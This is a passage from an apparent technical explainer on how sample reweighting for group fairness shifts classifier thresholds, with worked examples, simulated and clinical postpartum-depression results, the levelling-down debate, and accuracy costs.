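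This is the same as the formula for a group's threshold, with w(s, 0) as the cost of a false positive and w(s, 1) as the cost of a false negative, so the weights can be read as error costs. Under ratio weights, a false negative in the example counts 3.05 times as much as a false positive in group a, but only 0.81 times as much in group b. Under inverse-frequency weights, the figures are 5.67 and 1.5. These figures come from subgroup sizes alone and don't reflect how much errors harm the people concerned.

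Elkan also proved that multiplying the number of negative training examples by p* / (1 − p*) makes a standard classifier with a threshold of one half behave as if its threshold were p*. The distribution of features among the negatives must stay the same. For a threshold of 0.25, the factor is one third, which has the same effect as tripling the positives.

In the German credit data, accepting a bad client costs five times as much as turning away a good one, so the threshold for labelling someone a good risk should be 5/6, or about 0.83. Class-only weights, which reflect group sizes rather than costs, would set it at the base rate of 0.70. Elkan considers the cost table faulty, because turning down an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Correcting this changes the total costs but not the threshold, which depends only on the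 difference in cost between accepting and rejecting each type of client.

The shift also works in reverse. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, wanted to save researchers the trouble of collecting data on vast numbers of uneventful cases. Their example is a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher could collect every war and an equally large random sample of peaceful pairs, but a model trained on this sample would greatly overestimate the risk of war. King and Zeng describe a remedy called prior correction, which subtracts

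ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

from the model's constant term. Here τ is the share of positives in the population and ȳ their share in the sample. For the wars, the correction is about 5.67, so a score of 50 percent in the balanced sample corresponds to a real probability of 0.34 percent.

For group a, with τ = 0.15 and a weighted share of ȳ = 0.35, the formula gives the ratio shift of 1.12. Anyone who needs real probabilities from a weighted classifier can therefore subtract each group's shift from its log-odds. Without this step, a score of 50 percent for a member of group a means a real chance of 25 percent under ratio weights and 15 percent under inverse-frequency weights.

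For some standard methods, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then calculating the best decisions from the estimated probabilities. For group fairness, this would mean setting the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.55 directly. They would be easier to inspect and adjust than weights, but the decision-maker would need to know each person's group.

### When the formula holds

The derivation describes the odds in the weighted data. A trained classifier has the same odds only if it reproduces those data accurately. Ionescu and colleagues list the conditions for logistic regression, which models log-odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. The sample must be large, the model must have the right form and include group membership, and training must not penalise large parameters. Under these conditions, the shift changes only the constant and the group's coefficient.

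In a small sample, the uncertainty of the weights carries over to the thresholds. Group a's base rate of 15 percent comes from only 200 people, so the true rate, and with it the right threshold under inverse-frequency weights, could easily lie anywhere between 10 and 20 percent. Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. For a simple model with one feature, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the resulting error in the constant term:

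(share of positives − 0.5) / [n × share of positives × (1 − share of positives)]

With 200 people and 15 percent positives, the error is about −0.014, which is negligible next to a shift of 1.12. With 20 people, it is about −0.14.

If the model has the wrong form, for example a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, weighting also changes the feature coefficients. The line moves toward the people with large weights, and members of the same group no longer all shift by the same amount. King and Zeng report that weighting and prior correction give different results in this case, and that weighting is more robust if the sample is large.

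Decision trees are a more serious exception. A tree sorts people by a series of questions about their features and predicts from the labels of the training examples that end up in the same leaf. Elkan showed that changing the mix of labels has little effect on which questions standard methods choose. For one splitting criterion, it has no effect at all. The mix does affect pruning, the step that removes branches, and if one label is very rare, a common method may prune the tree down to a single prediction for everyone. Weights also change the proportion of positives in a leaf, but only if the leaf contains both labels. A leaf with nothing but positives is 100 percent positive at any weight. (Neural networks that fit every training label perfectly raise a similar problem.)

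### Why a gap remains on real data

Ratio weights and inverse-frequency weights both make label and group independent in the weighted training data. The classifier can still label different shares of the two groups positive, because it makes predictions about real people, and the real base rates still differ. Kamiran and Calders define discrimination separately for a set of labels and for a classifier's predictions. Their weights reduce discrimination in the training labels to zero, and they measured discrimination in the predictions on unmodified test data.

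The remaining gap has a simple form if both groups end up with the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Writing each group's predicted-positive rate in terms of its base rate and these two rates, and subtracting one group's from the other's, gives

remaining difference = (base rate of a − base rate of b) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The statistical parity gap is the absolute value of this difference. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier labels actual positives and actual negatives as positive at the same rate, in which case its predictions don't help distinguish the two classes. Among classifiers that satisfy the condition, better ones have larger gaps, and a perfect classifier's gap equals the full difference in base rates.

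*FairReweighing* proves that ratio weights meet the condition in the training data if, among people with the same label, features have the same distribution in both groups. The weighted probability of a positive label then depends only on a person's features, because the weights remove the difference in base rates, which was the only information that group membership added. The same argument works for inverse-frequency weights.

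To see how the thresholds affect predictions, suppose each of the 1,000 people has a single feature. In both groups, it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. Each additional unit of the feature then adds 2 to a person's log-odds. The thresholds from the first table give the following results.

| Scheme | Labelled positive in a (of 200) | Labelled positive in b (of 800) | Parity gap | Overall rate | True positive rates, a and b | False positive rates, a and b |
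|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, or attribute-only | 22 (11%) | 307 (38%) | 27.4 points | 33% | 55% and 79% | 3% and 11% |
| Class-only | 30 (15%) | 366 (46%) | 30.7 points | 40% | 67% and 87% | 6% and 19% |
| Independence ratio | 39 (19%) | 287 (36%) | 16.5 points | 33% | 76% and 76% | 10% and 10% |
| Subgroup inverse frequency | 52 (26%) | 345 (43%) | 17.1 points | 40% | 84% and 84% | 16% and 16% |

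In the ratio-weighted data, the classifier labels 32.6 percent of each group positive, so prediction and group are independent. Among the real people, the rates are 19 and 36 percent, a gap of 25 × (0.755 − 0.095) = 16.5 points. The gap also remained in simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, where ratio weights roughly halved it.

The two schemes that remove the association score almost the same on the usual fairness measures, with equal opportunity gaps of zero and parity gaps that differ by less than a point. But inverse-frequency weights give the positive label to about 70 more people out of 1,000 than the other scheme does. Their overall positive rate is almost the same as with class-only weights because both include the same common shift. If the labels were reversed, so that 65 percent of people were positive, inverse-frequency weights would instead lower the overall rate from 67 to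 60 percent.

Ratio weights hardly change the overall rate in this example, but this may not hold in other cases. When a threshold moves, the number of predictions that change depends on how many people have scores close to it. A small threshold shift in a group with many borderline cases can change more predictions than a large shift in a group whose members mostly have very high or very low scores.

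Real features rarely meet the condition exactly. In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu also tested ratio weights on heart disease data with gender as the sensitive attribute. The difference in true positive rates fell from 12 percentage points to 1, but the average of the differences in true and false positive rates fell only from 7.3 to 4.8 points. This implies that the false positive rates differed by roughly 10 points after reweighting. In such cases, the remaining parity gap can be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

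### How the thresholds compare with optimal ones

Someone who wants a smaller parity gap could ask for the thresholds that achieve it with the fewest errors. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived them for classifiers that see the attribute. If group a has the lower predicted-positive rate, the optimal thresholds are

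½ − k / P(a) for group a and ½ + k / P(b) for group b

where P(a) and P(b) are the groups' shares of the population and k depends on how small the gap has to be. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each changed prediction has a larger effect on its rate. One more positive prediction adds half a percentage point in a group of 200, but only an eighth of a point in a group of 800. In the 1,000-node example, group a's threshold should therefore move four times as far as group b's.

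Ratio weights come close to this. They lower group a's threshold by 0.25 and raise group b's by 0.05, a ratio of nearly five to one. Inverse-frequency weights lower both thresholds, which no optimal rule of this form would do. Yang and colleagues prove more generally, for several fairness criteria, that if the classifier sees the attribute, an optimal rule never lowers the advantaged group's threshold or raises the disadvantaged group's.

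Inverse-frequency weights fit the pattern if missing a positive is worse than a false positive. Zeng and colleagues show that when the two errors have unequal costs, the cost-based threshold replaces ½. Starting from the overall base rate of 0.35 and setting k = 0.04 gives 0.35 − 0.04/0.2 = 0.15 and 0.35 + 0.04/0.8 = 0.40, which are the two inverse-frequency thresholds. The groups' base rates, weighted by group size, average to the overall base rate, so with two groups their distances from it are always inversely proportional to group size. Unless they reverse the gap in predicted-positive rates, inverse-frequency weights are therefore an optimal way to reduce it, but only for someone who considers a missed positive 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, times as bad as a false positive.

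A starting point of 0.35 is justified in its own right if the aim is to recognise both labels equally well. In *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) studied a measure that averages the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. They proved that either training with balanced classes or adjusting the threshold after training leads to the best possible classifier by this measure, given enough data and some mild conditions.

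Neither weighting formula is designed to produce a particular gap in predicted-positive rates. In the bell-curve example, closing the gap completely with the fewest errors would require thresholds of about 0.09 for group a and 0.60 for group b. The classifier would then find 90 percent of the true positives in group a but only 72 percent in group b, and it would wrongly label 24 percent of group a's negatives positive, compared with 8 percent in group b. The required threshold shifts are about twice as large as those from ratio weights, so squaring the ratio weights would reduce the gap to less than one percentage point. The right power would be different on other data.

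Zeng and colleagues therefore choose weights by trial. To give a group the threshold H, they multiply the share of its positives by 1 − H and the share of its negatives by H, which follows from the threshold formula. Their algorithm resamples the data accordingly, trains a classifier, measures the gap in its predictions and adjusts k until the gap is as small as the user wants. This takes several rounds of training, whereas the fixed formulas need only one.

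### When the model cannot see the group

Many classifiers do not receive the sensitive attribute at all. Such a classifier must give the same score to everyone with the same features, so it cannot shift one group without the other. Adding up the groups in the weighted data gives

weighted odds = real odds × (average weight of positives with features x) / (average weight of negatives with features x)

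The shift is the logarithm of the last fraction, and it now depends on the features because the mix of groups does. For features that only members of group a have, the shift is the same as group a's shift in a classifier that sees the attribute. If both groups share the features, the shift is a compromise between the two groups' shifts.

Suppose 80 members of group a and 20 members of group b have the same features, and 40 percent of each group are truly positive. With ratio weights, the positives have an average weight of 2.04 and the negatives 0.83, so the threshold is about 0.29 and the classifier labels all 100 people positive. If group membership were also an input, the classifier would label the 20 members of group b negative, because 40 percent is below their threshold of 0.55.

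Members of group a can lose positive labels in the same way. Suppose five of them share their features with 95 members of group b, and each of these 100 people has a 52 percent chance of being positive. With the weights, the threshold for them is about 0.53, so the classifier labels them all negative. Without the weights, which are meant to help group a, it would have labelled them all positive.

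Yang and colleagues show that such effects also occur without weighting. When the classifier is not given the attribute, even the optimal rule for a particular fairness requirement can help or harm either group, and can move both in the same direction, depending on the data.

Attribute-only weights have no effect when the classifier can see the attribute, but when it cannot, they move its probabilities toward those of the scarcer group. If the features carried no information, an attribute-blind classifier would give everyone in the 1,000-node example a score of 35 percent without weights and 27.5 percent with them, because the weights lower the share of positives.

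Ratio weights may have no effect on a classifier that does not use the group attribute. In the bell-curve example, the feature gives no information about group beyond what the label gives, so the average ratio weight is 1 among both positives and negatives at every value of the feature. Dropping the attribute and training without weights produces exactly the same predictions as training with the attribute and ratio weights, including the 16.5-point gap.

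Kamiran and Calders warn that removing the sensitive attribute does not prevent discrimination in general, because other features can act as proxies for it. In a graph, a person's neighbours may be such proxies. Ratio weights affect an attribute-blind model only to the extent that its features contain information about the attribute.

The optimal threshold also varies with the features when the classifier does not use the sensitive attribute. According to Zeng and colleagues, it is lower for people whose features are more typical of the disadvantaged group and higher for those whose features are more typical of the other group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends this to several attributes at once, such as race and sex. Each person's threshold then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that they belong to each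 combined group, given their features. These probabilities have to be estimated, which is difficult for combined groups with few members.

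## Measured effects on who is labelled positive and who is missed

Ratio weights should lower the predicted-positive rate of the group with the higher base rate and raise that of the other group. Ionescu and colleagues measured the size of these changes on simulated people, whose true labels they knew. They are mainly interested in healthcare, where a positive label often means that a patient is ill and a false negative is a sick patient the model misses.

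### Ratio weights on simulated patients

Each simulated dataset contained 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The classifiers received each person's group membership and three features unrelated to it. Group B always had a base rate of about 10 percent. Group A had a base rate of about 7, 10 or 13.5 percent and made up either a fifth or half of the population. The researchers ran each of the six resulting conditions 3,000 times. In every run, they trained the classifiers with and without ratio weights on the same data, so any difference between the two versions comes from the weights.

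When both groups had a base rate of 10 percent, the weights changed almost nothing. The table gives the results for logistic regression in the other four conditions.

| Group A's share of people and base rate | Labelled positive in A | Labelled positive in B | False negative rate of the group with the higher base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, base rate 13.5% | 12.6% to 11.1% | 8.5% to 9.0% | A: up 6.1 points |
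| 50%, base rate 13.5% | 12.6% to 11.7% | 8.5% to 9.5% | A: up 3.6 points |
| 20%, base rate 7% | 4.7% to 6.4% | 8.5% to 8.1% | B: up 2.0 points |
| 50%, base rate 7% | 4.7% to 5.8% | 8.5% to 7.5% | B: up 5.3 points |

The statistical parity gap fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A had the higher base rate and from 3.8 to 1.7 points when it had the lower. Ratio weights changed the overall predicted-positive rate, calculated from the two groups' rates and sizes, by less than a tenth of a point in all four conditions.

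The remaining gap of 2.1 points is what the identity for equal error rates predicts. In the first row of the table, group A's true positive rate with weights was 63.2 percent, and its predicted-positive rate implies a false positive rate of about 3 percent. Multiplying the 3.5-point difference in base rates by 0.632 − 0.030 gives 2.1 points. (The error rates were only roughly equal. The model still missed about 2 points more of the sick people in group B than in group A.)

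In that condition, group A's false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. Out of 10,000 members of the group, 1,350 are sick, and the weighted model misses about 82 more of them. Group B's false negative rate fell by only about 2 points, so 74 percent of the narrowing of the gap between the groups came from the model getting worse at finding sick members of group A. That share was 42 percent when the groups were equally large and 15 percent when the group with the higher base rate was the majority.

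In a population of 10,000, with 2,000 people in group A and 8,000 in group B, the reweighted model misses about 16 more patients in group A and about 17 fewer in group B. The total number missed and the overall accuracy hardly change, but the group that loses is a quarter the size of the group that gains.

Small groups lose more because they start further from the overall base rate. When group A is a fifth of the population, the overall base rate is 10.7 percent, 0.7 points above group B's and 2.8 points below group A's. When the groups are equally large, the overall rate is halfway between theirs, at about 11.8 percent.

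Besides group size, the rise in the false negative rate depends on the share of sick people who score near the threshold. With equally large groups, the rate rose by 5.3 points in group B when B had the higher base rate, but by only 3.6 points in group A when A did. The log-odds shifts were similar, at −0.16 to −0.18, but more of the sick people in group B had scores near the threshold, so more of them fell below it.

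### Results for other classifiers

Ionescu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five more classifiers: a logistic regression that penalises large parameters, a decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees), gradient boosting and a small neural network. Across the six classifiers, the false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points for a minority with the higher base rate and by 1.4 to 2.3 points for a majority with the higher base rate.

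The decision tree was the exception to the improvement in parity. When group A was a minority with the higher base rate, the unweighted tree missed almost the same share of sick people in both groups. Weighting raised group A's false negative rate by 4.5 points and left group B's almost unchanged, so the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.3 points. Unequal base rates are therefore not enough reason to expect a gap in missed cases, and it is worth measuring the unweighted model's errors before weighting.

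The other tree-based models also showed smaller effects than logistic regression, partly because their false negative rates differed less to begin with. Still, the results were broadly consistent across six classifiers, which suggests that the shift matters in practice even if a model's form is not exactly right.

The simulations are less informative about models that do not receive group membership. Only the simulated group variable contained information about group, whereas real clinical models often leave out race but keep features associated with it.

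### The same patients with inverse-frequency weights

Ionescu and colleagues tested only ratio weights, but they published the formula that generated their data. It is therefore possible to calculate what inverse-frequency weights would do, assuming a classifier that has learned the true probabilities. The log-odds shifts are

−ln(0.135 / 0.865) = +1.86 for group A and −ln(0.10 / 0.90) = +2.20 for group B

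so the thresholds fall from 50 percent to 13.5 and 10 percent. The last column of the next table is the result of this calculation, not a published finding. The same method reproduces the published predicted-positive rates in the other two columns to within about a tenth of a point.

| Group A a fifth of the population, base rate 13.5% | No weights | Ratio weights | Inverse-frequency weights (calculated) |
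|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive in A | 12.6% | 11.1% | about 24% |
| Labelled positive in B | 8.5% | 9.0% | about 22% |
| False negative rate in A | 31% | 37% | about 6% |
| False negative rate in B | 41% | 39% | about 6% |

Both schemes leave a statistical parity gap of about 2 points, but ratio weights label 9 percent of the population positive and inverse-frequency weights label 22 percent. Among 10,000 people, switching from ratio weights to inverse-frequency weights would reduce missed patients from about 410 to about 70 and increase healthy people labelled sick from about 280 to about 1,200.

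That trade-off is good if a positive label leads to a short conversation with a nurse, and probably bad if it leads to surgery. The parity gap doesn't measure whether the trade-off is good.

### Postpartum depression in hospital and insurance records

Several research teams have used ratio weights in models of postpartum depression, and the effect depended on how the data recorded the illness.

*Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used records of 573,634 women covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Women were labelled positive if a clinician had recognised their depression. After adjustment for risk factors, White women's odds of being labelled positive were about twice those of Black women. An unweighted logistic regression carried this difference into its predictions. The ratio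 of the two groups' predicted-positive rates, called disparate impact, was 0.31, where 1 means equal rates. Ratio weights raised it to 0.79 and reduced the difference in true positive rates from 19 percentage points to 2.

Removing race from the model helped less, raising the ratio to 0.61 and leaving a 5-point difference in true positive rates. The researchers also predicted whether women would use mental health services after giving birth. For that outcome, ratio weights raised the ratio from 0.45 to 0.85, according to the scoping review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*.

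Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, instead predicted the results of a depression questionnaire at a Los Angeles hospital. The hospital routinely screens all patients after a live birth, so the label depends less on who gets to see a specialist. Among 19,430 patients, the odds of screening positive were 1.47 times as high for racial and ethnic minority patients as for non-Hispanic White patients on one questionnaire, and 1.38 times as high on the other.

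Here the unweighted models' predicted-positive rate was on average 23.8 points higher for minority patients than for non-Hispanic White patients, and their false negative rate was 18.4 points lower. Ratio weights reduced the first difference to 2.2 points and reversed the second, leaving minority patients with a false negative rate 1.8 points higher. Wong and colleagues warn that weighting may bring back bias against minority patients, who already face underdiagnosis.

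The unweighted models probably exaggerated the real difference, since odds that are 1.47 times as high correspond to base rates at most 10 points apart, however common the condition is. The models were also weak, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A weak model can rely heavily on race if it has few better predictors, and once weighting removes the association with race, it has little else to separate the groups. By the identity, the remaining gap should be small in such cases because the true positive rate is not much higher than the false positive rate.

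These averages are differences between groups, so they do not show whether the weighted models missed more minority patients or fewer White ones. This is harder to guess because Wong and colleagues first balanced the labels by discarding some patients who screened negative, which by itself raises predicted-positive rates in every group. If they calculated the weights after this step, the two steps together would have the same effect on the thresholds as inverse-frequency weights.

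In the work of Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, both groups' rates fell. They prepared a model of postpartum depression for use at an urban academic medical centre, and tested it on later patients from the same centre and on records from a wider research network. They report both the difference and the ratio between the predicted-positive rates of White and non-White patients, and together these determine the rates themselves:

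White rate = difference / (1 − ratio)

Two of the models received no information about race, and only one of them was trained with ratio weights. On the centre's 2019 patients, the unweighted model labelled 18.4 percent of White patients and 9.0 percent of non-White patients positive, while the weighted model labelled 14.2 and 6.7 percent positive. The difference between the groups was smaller with weighting, at 7.5 points instead of 9.4, but non-White patients received a quarter fewer positive predictions. The ratio of the non-White rate to the White rate moved slightly further from equality, from 0.49 to 0.47. Across all patients, the share of true cases that the model identified fell from 94 to 72 percent.

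The weights alone do not seem to explain such a large fall. Ratio weights are meant to leave the overall share of positives unchanged. The share of true cases found fell by slightly more in the research network, from 94 to 71 percent, even though the two groups had nearly identical recorded rates there. Some other difference in how the team trained the models may have contributed. For clinical use, the team chose the unweighted model without race because they considered a missed patient worse than an unnecessary referral to education or social work.

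In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used US records from 2015 to 2019 to predict which outpatients would stop taking medication for opioid addiction too early. The original models overestimated this risk for Black patients. The team tried reweighting, fairness constraints during training and adjusted thresholds. These methods reduced particular gaps, but often raised error rates for other subgroups or made the model less accurate overall. Patients wrongly flagged as likely to stop may be monitored unnecessarily, and those the model misses may not be offered help in time.

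### The dispute over levelling down

A method can close the gap between two groups by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for achieving fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-performing groups down to the level of the worst off. They blame the practice of defining fairness as a small difference between groups. Under that definition, missing more sick people in the better-off group is as good as missing fewer in the worse-off group. They also argue that researchers rarely measure or report the evidence needed to justify such losses.

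Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that existing fairness methods for image recognition reduced performance in all groups, and reduced it most in the groups with the best results.

The results for ratio weights are more mixed. In the simulations with logistic regression, one group lost and the other gained. Similarly, in Mittelstadt and colleagues' own test on the German credit data, women gained and men lost. The decision tree shows levelling down more clearly, at least for missed patients, since group A lost and group B gained almost nothing.

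Yang and colleagues explain how both groups can lose positive labels under a rule that has no access to the sensitive attribute, even if the rule is optimal. Such a rule may narrow the gap by withdrawing positive labels from people whose features are typical of the advantaged group. Members of the disadvantaged group who have those features, whom Yang and colleagues call "masked", then lose their positive labels too. Both groups' rates fall, and the gap narrows because those features are more common in the advantaged group. The two postpartum depression models that do not use race may be an example, although the size of the fall suggests that it had other causes too.

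More positive predictions also do not always help a group. Yang and colleagues prove that an optimal rule with access to the attribute can lower but never raise the disadvantaged group's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. In lending, the extra borrowers would be less likely to repay, and a default would damage their credit records. The simulated patients fit this pattern on a small scale. Their published rates imply that precision fell from about 69 to 68 percent in the group that gained positive predictions and rose from about 74 to 77 percent in the group that lost them.

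Whether one group's loss is avoidable depends partly on what a positive label gives people. A bank with a fixed number of loans can offer more to one group only by offering fewer to the other, the situation Kamiran and Calders had in mind. Diagnosis is different because detecting depression in one patient does not require missing it in another. Follow-up care may still be scarce, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, but a hospital can often handle a few more false alarms.

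For such cases, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints, which require acceptable performance in every group instead of equal performance. Suppose a hospital allowed the model to miss at most 35 percent of sick people in any group. In the first simulated condition without weights, group A meets this standard with a false negative rate of 31 percent, but group B fails it at 41 percent. With ratio weights, both groups fail, at 37 and 39 percent, even though the gap has almost closed. Lowering only group B's threshold in the unweighted model could meet the standard without missing more sick people in group A, but it would produce more false positives in group B. Ionescu and colleagues similarly suggest group-specific thresholds that equalise false negative rates, but they did not test this.

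The best reply to the levelling-down objection is that recorded base rates may be wrong. Ionescu and colleagues make this point about their own results, which assume accurate labels. If a minority really has more depression and the records are complete, ratio weights make the model miss more cases in that group. But if doctors diagnose its members less often, the group appears to have a low base rate, and the weights raise its predicted-positive rate, which may correct part of the error in the data.

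Evidence on postpartum depression supports this possibility. Among the Medicaid patients, Black women had fewer recorded diagnoses than White women, while in Los Angeles minority patients were more likely to screen positive on a questionnaire. The two populations differ, so the comparison does not prove that the Medicaid records missed cases. But Wong and colleagues also cite research in which Black and Latina women were less likely than White women to start mental health care after a birth. Questionnaires may also understate depression, because low-income urban Black women have reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

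Ratio weights can correct such errors only by accident, because the formula uses recorded labels and includes no estimate of how many cases are missing. Suppose 13.5 percent of a minority were sick, but doctors had recorded only about half of the cases, leaving a base rate of 7 percent. If the recorded cases followed the same pattern as in the simulation, ratio weights would raise the group's predicted-positive rate from 4.7 to 6.4 percent, which is closer to the true rate but still less than half of it. Liu and colleagues tried to address this by replacing the recorded rate in their weights with a published estimate that one in seven women has postpartum depression. But a single figure for all women corrects only the overall level and doesn't show which group has more undiagnosed cases.

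## What reweighting costs in accuracy

Narrowing the gap between two groups' predicted-positive rates means changing some people's predicted labels. If the old predictions were right, every change adds an error. Kamiran and Calders calculated the smallest number of errors that any method, including reweighting, must make to narrow the gap by a given amount.

### The price of a smaller gap

They start from a perfect classifier, whose predictions match every label, so its statistical parity gap equals the difference in base rates. If the overall predicted-positive rate has to stay the same, then

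loss of accuracy = 2 × P(a) × P(b) × reduction in the gap

where P(a) and P(b) are the groups' shares of the population. In the 1,000-node example, group a has 200 members and a base rate of 15 percent, and group b has 800 members and a base rate of 40 percent. Closing the 25-point gap costs 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 8 points of accuracy. That is 80 errors: 40 negative members of group a get a positive label and 40 positive members of group b get a negative one, which puts both groups at 35 percent.

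The proof relies on the fact that only false positives in the group with the lower rate and false negatives in the group with the higher rate narrow the gap. One error of each kind leaves the overall rate unchanged. In the example, each such pair raises group a's rate by 0.5 points and lowers group b's by 0.125, so closing a 25-point gap takes 40 pairs.

If the overall rate is free to change, the formula becomes

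loss of accuracy = share of the smaller group × reduction in the gap

and the cost falls to 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 points. All 50 errors are now false positives in group a, because a single changed prediction moves the rate of a small group further. The overall rate rises from 35 to 40 percent. Had the small group been the one with the higher base rate, the cheapest solution would have been to take positive labels away from its members. For groups of equal size, the two formulas give the same result.

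Real classifiers make mistakes, so changing a prediction sometimes corrects an error. If A is the classifier's accuracy, a change made at random makes a correct prediction wrong with probability A and a wrong one correct with probability 1 − A. Kamiran and Calders therefore multiply both formulas by the difference, 2A − 1. A classifier with 86 percent accuracy loses 72 percent as much accuracy as a perfect one would.

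### Why the first reductions are cheap

Most classifiers produce a score as well as a label, so a method can use the scores to choose which labels to change instead of picking them at random. If someone has a 45 percent chance of being positive, switching their label from negative to positive is wrong 55 percent of the time and right 45 percent of the time, which adds 0.1 errors on average. For someone with a 25 percent chance, the same switch adds 0.5 errors. A method that starts with the people closest to the threshold therefore loses very little accuracy at first.

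In the bell-curve version of the 1,000-node example, the classifier without weights has an accuracy of 85.8 percent and a gap of 27.4 points. Ratio weights reduce the gap by 10.9 points and accuracy by 0.6 points. Random changes that reduced the gap by the same amount would have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Closing the remaining 16.5 points of the gap with the best possible group thresholds lowers accuracy by another 2.3 points, which is about two and a half times as much accuracy lost per point of gap closed as with the ratio weights.

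Kamiran and Calders found a curve of this shape on census data with three types of classifier. The curve straightened toward the end because only people with confident predictions were left to switch. The classifiers on these curves use the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Kamiran and Calders want to avoid that, so they treat the curves as a limit to approach.

### The Census Income experiment

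Kamiran and Calders ran their main test on the Census Income data, using records of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among the 32,650 men than among the 16,192 women. According to the first formula, a perfect classifier would have to lose 8.6 points of accuracy to remove this gap. They used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

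An uncorrected decision tree had an accuracy of 86.05 percent and a gap of 16.48 points. Removing sex from the data left the gap almost unchanged at 16.65 points, though in a Dutch census the same step reduced it from 34.91 to 17.92 points. With preferential sampling, the tree's gap fell to 3.32 points and its accuracy to 84.3 percent. This 1.75-point loss of accuracy is well below the 4.2-point loss that random changes would have caused. But it is nearly a fifth of the uncorrected tree's advantage over labelling everyone a low earner, which is right about 76 percent of the time.

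Reweighing kept accuracy high, but relabelling and preferential sampling combined high accuracy with a small gap in predicted-positive rates between groups better than reweighing and uniform sampling did. Reweighing's weakness was therefore probably the remaining gap. This ranking is plausible because relabelling and preferential sampling focus on people near the border between the two labels, whereas reweighing applies the same ratio weight to everyone in a subgroup.

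Kamiran and Calders relabelled the data and then trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the k most similar people. As k rose from 1 to 19, both accuracy and the remaining gap between groups increased. Averaging over more people makes a classifier less sensitive to both noise and corrections in its training data.

### The statistical cost of unequal weights

Weights have a second cost, which comes from sampling noise. Suppose someone estimates an average from independent observations that each have variance σ². The variance of the weighted average is

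σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)²

whereas n equally weighted observations give σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the 1,000-node example, the weights add up to 1,000 under both schemes. Their squares add up to about 1,071 for ratio weights and 2,776 for inverse-frequency weights, which gives the earlier figures of 934 and 360. Random error is about 3 percent larger with ratio weights than without weights, and 67 percent larger with inverse-frequency weights. The 30 positive members of group a contribute three quarters of the 2,776.

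For inverse-frequency weights with four subgroups, the formula simplifies to 16 divided by the sum of 1/n(s, y), so the effective sample size cannot exceed 16 times the size of the smallest subgroup, however many examples the others contain. A training set of 100 nodes with subgroups of 5, 30, 30 and 35 is equivalent to about 54 equally weighted nodes. Damping the inverse-frequency weights by taking their square root raises the effective size in the 1,000-node example from 360 to about 850.

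The formula applies to estimates of an overall average, so it is only a rough guide to a classifier's accuracy. Noise does the most harm to a flexible model trained on little data. With 100,000 examples in the same proportions, inverse-frequency weights would leave an effective size of 36,000, and the extra noise would hardly matter to a simple model. Moving the thresholds would still lower accuracy by the same amount. In Han and colleagues' experiment with biographies, giving 56 subgroups equal weight lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, and the extra noise and the moved thresholds probably both contributed.

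### What overall accuracy hides

Reweighting can change many predictions while reducing accuracy only slightly. In the bell-curve example, ratio weights raise the number of predicted positives by 17 in group a and lower it by about 20 in group b, but total errors rise by only six. Group a has 11 more false positives and 6 fewer missed positives, while group b has 9 fewer false positives and 10 more missed positives. Most of these changes cancel out in the total. The same happened in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, where accuracy hardly changed but the number of missed patients fell in one group and rose in the other.

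Missing positives also barely lowers accuracy when positives are rare. If 2 percent of people are ill, a model that misses half of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

Researchers therefore often report other measures, such as balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC. Balanced accuracy, which Menon and colleagues studied, is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. F1 leaves out true negatives. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The table gives these measures for the bell-curve example, calculated on the actual, unweighted population.

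| Scheme | Parity gap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 27.4 points | 85.8% | 83.7% | 0.791 | 0.927 |
| Class-only | 30.7 points | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.796 | 0.927 |
| Independence ratio | 16.5 points | 85.2% | 83.0% | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Subgroup inverse frequency | 17.1 points | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.788 | 0.921 |
| Group thresholds that close the gap | about 0 | 83.0% | 80.8% | 0.752 | 0.927 |

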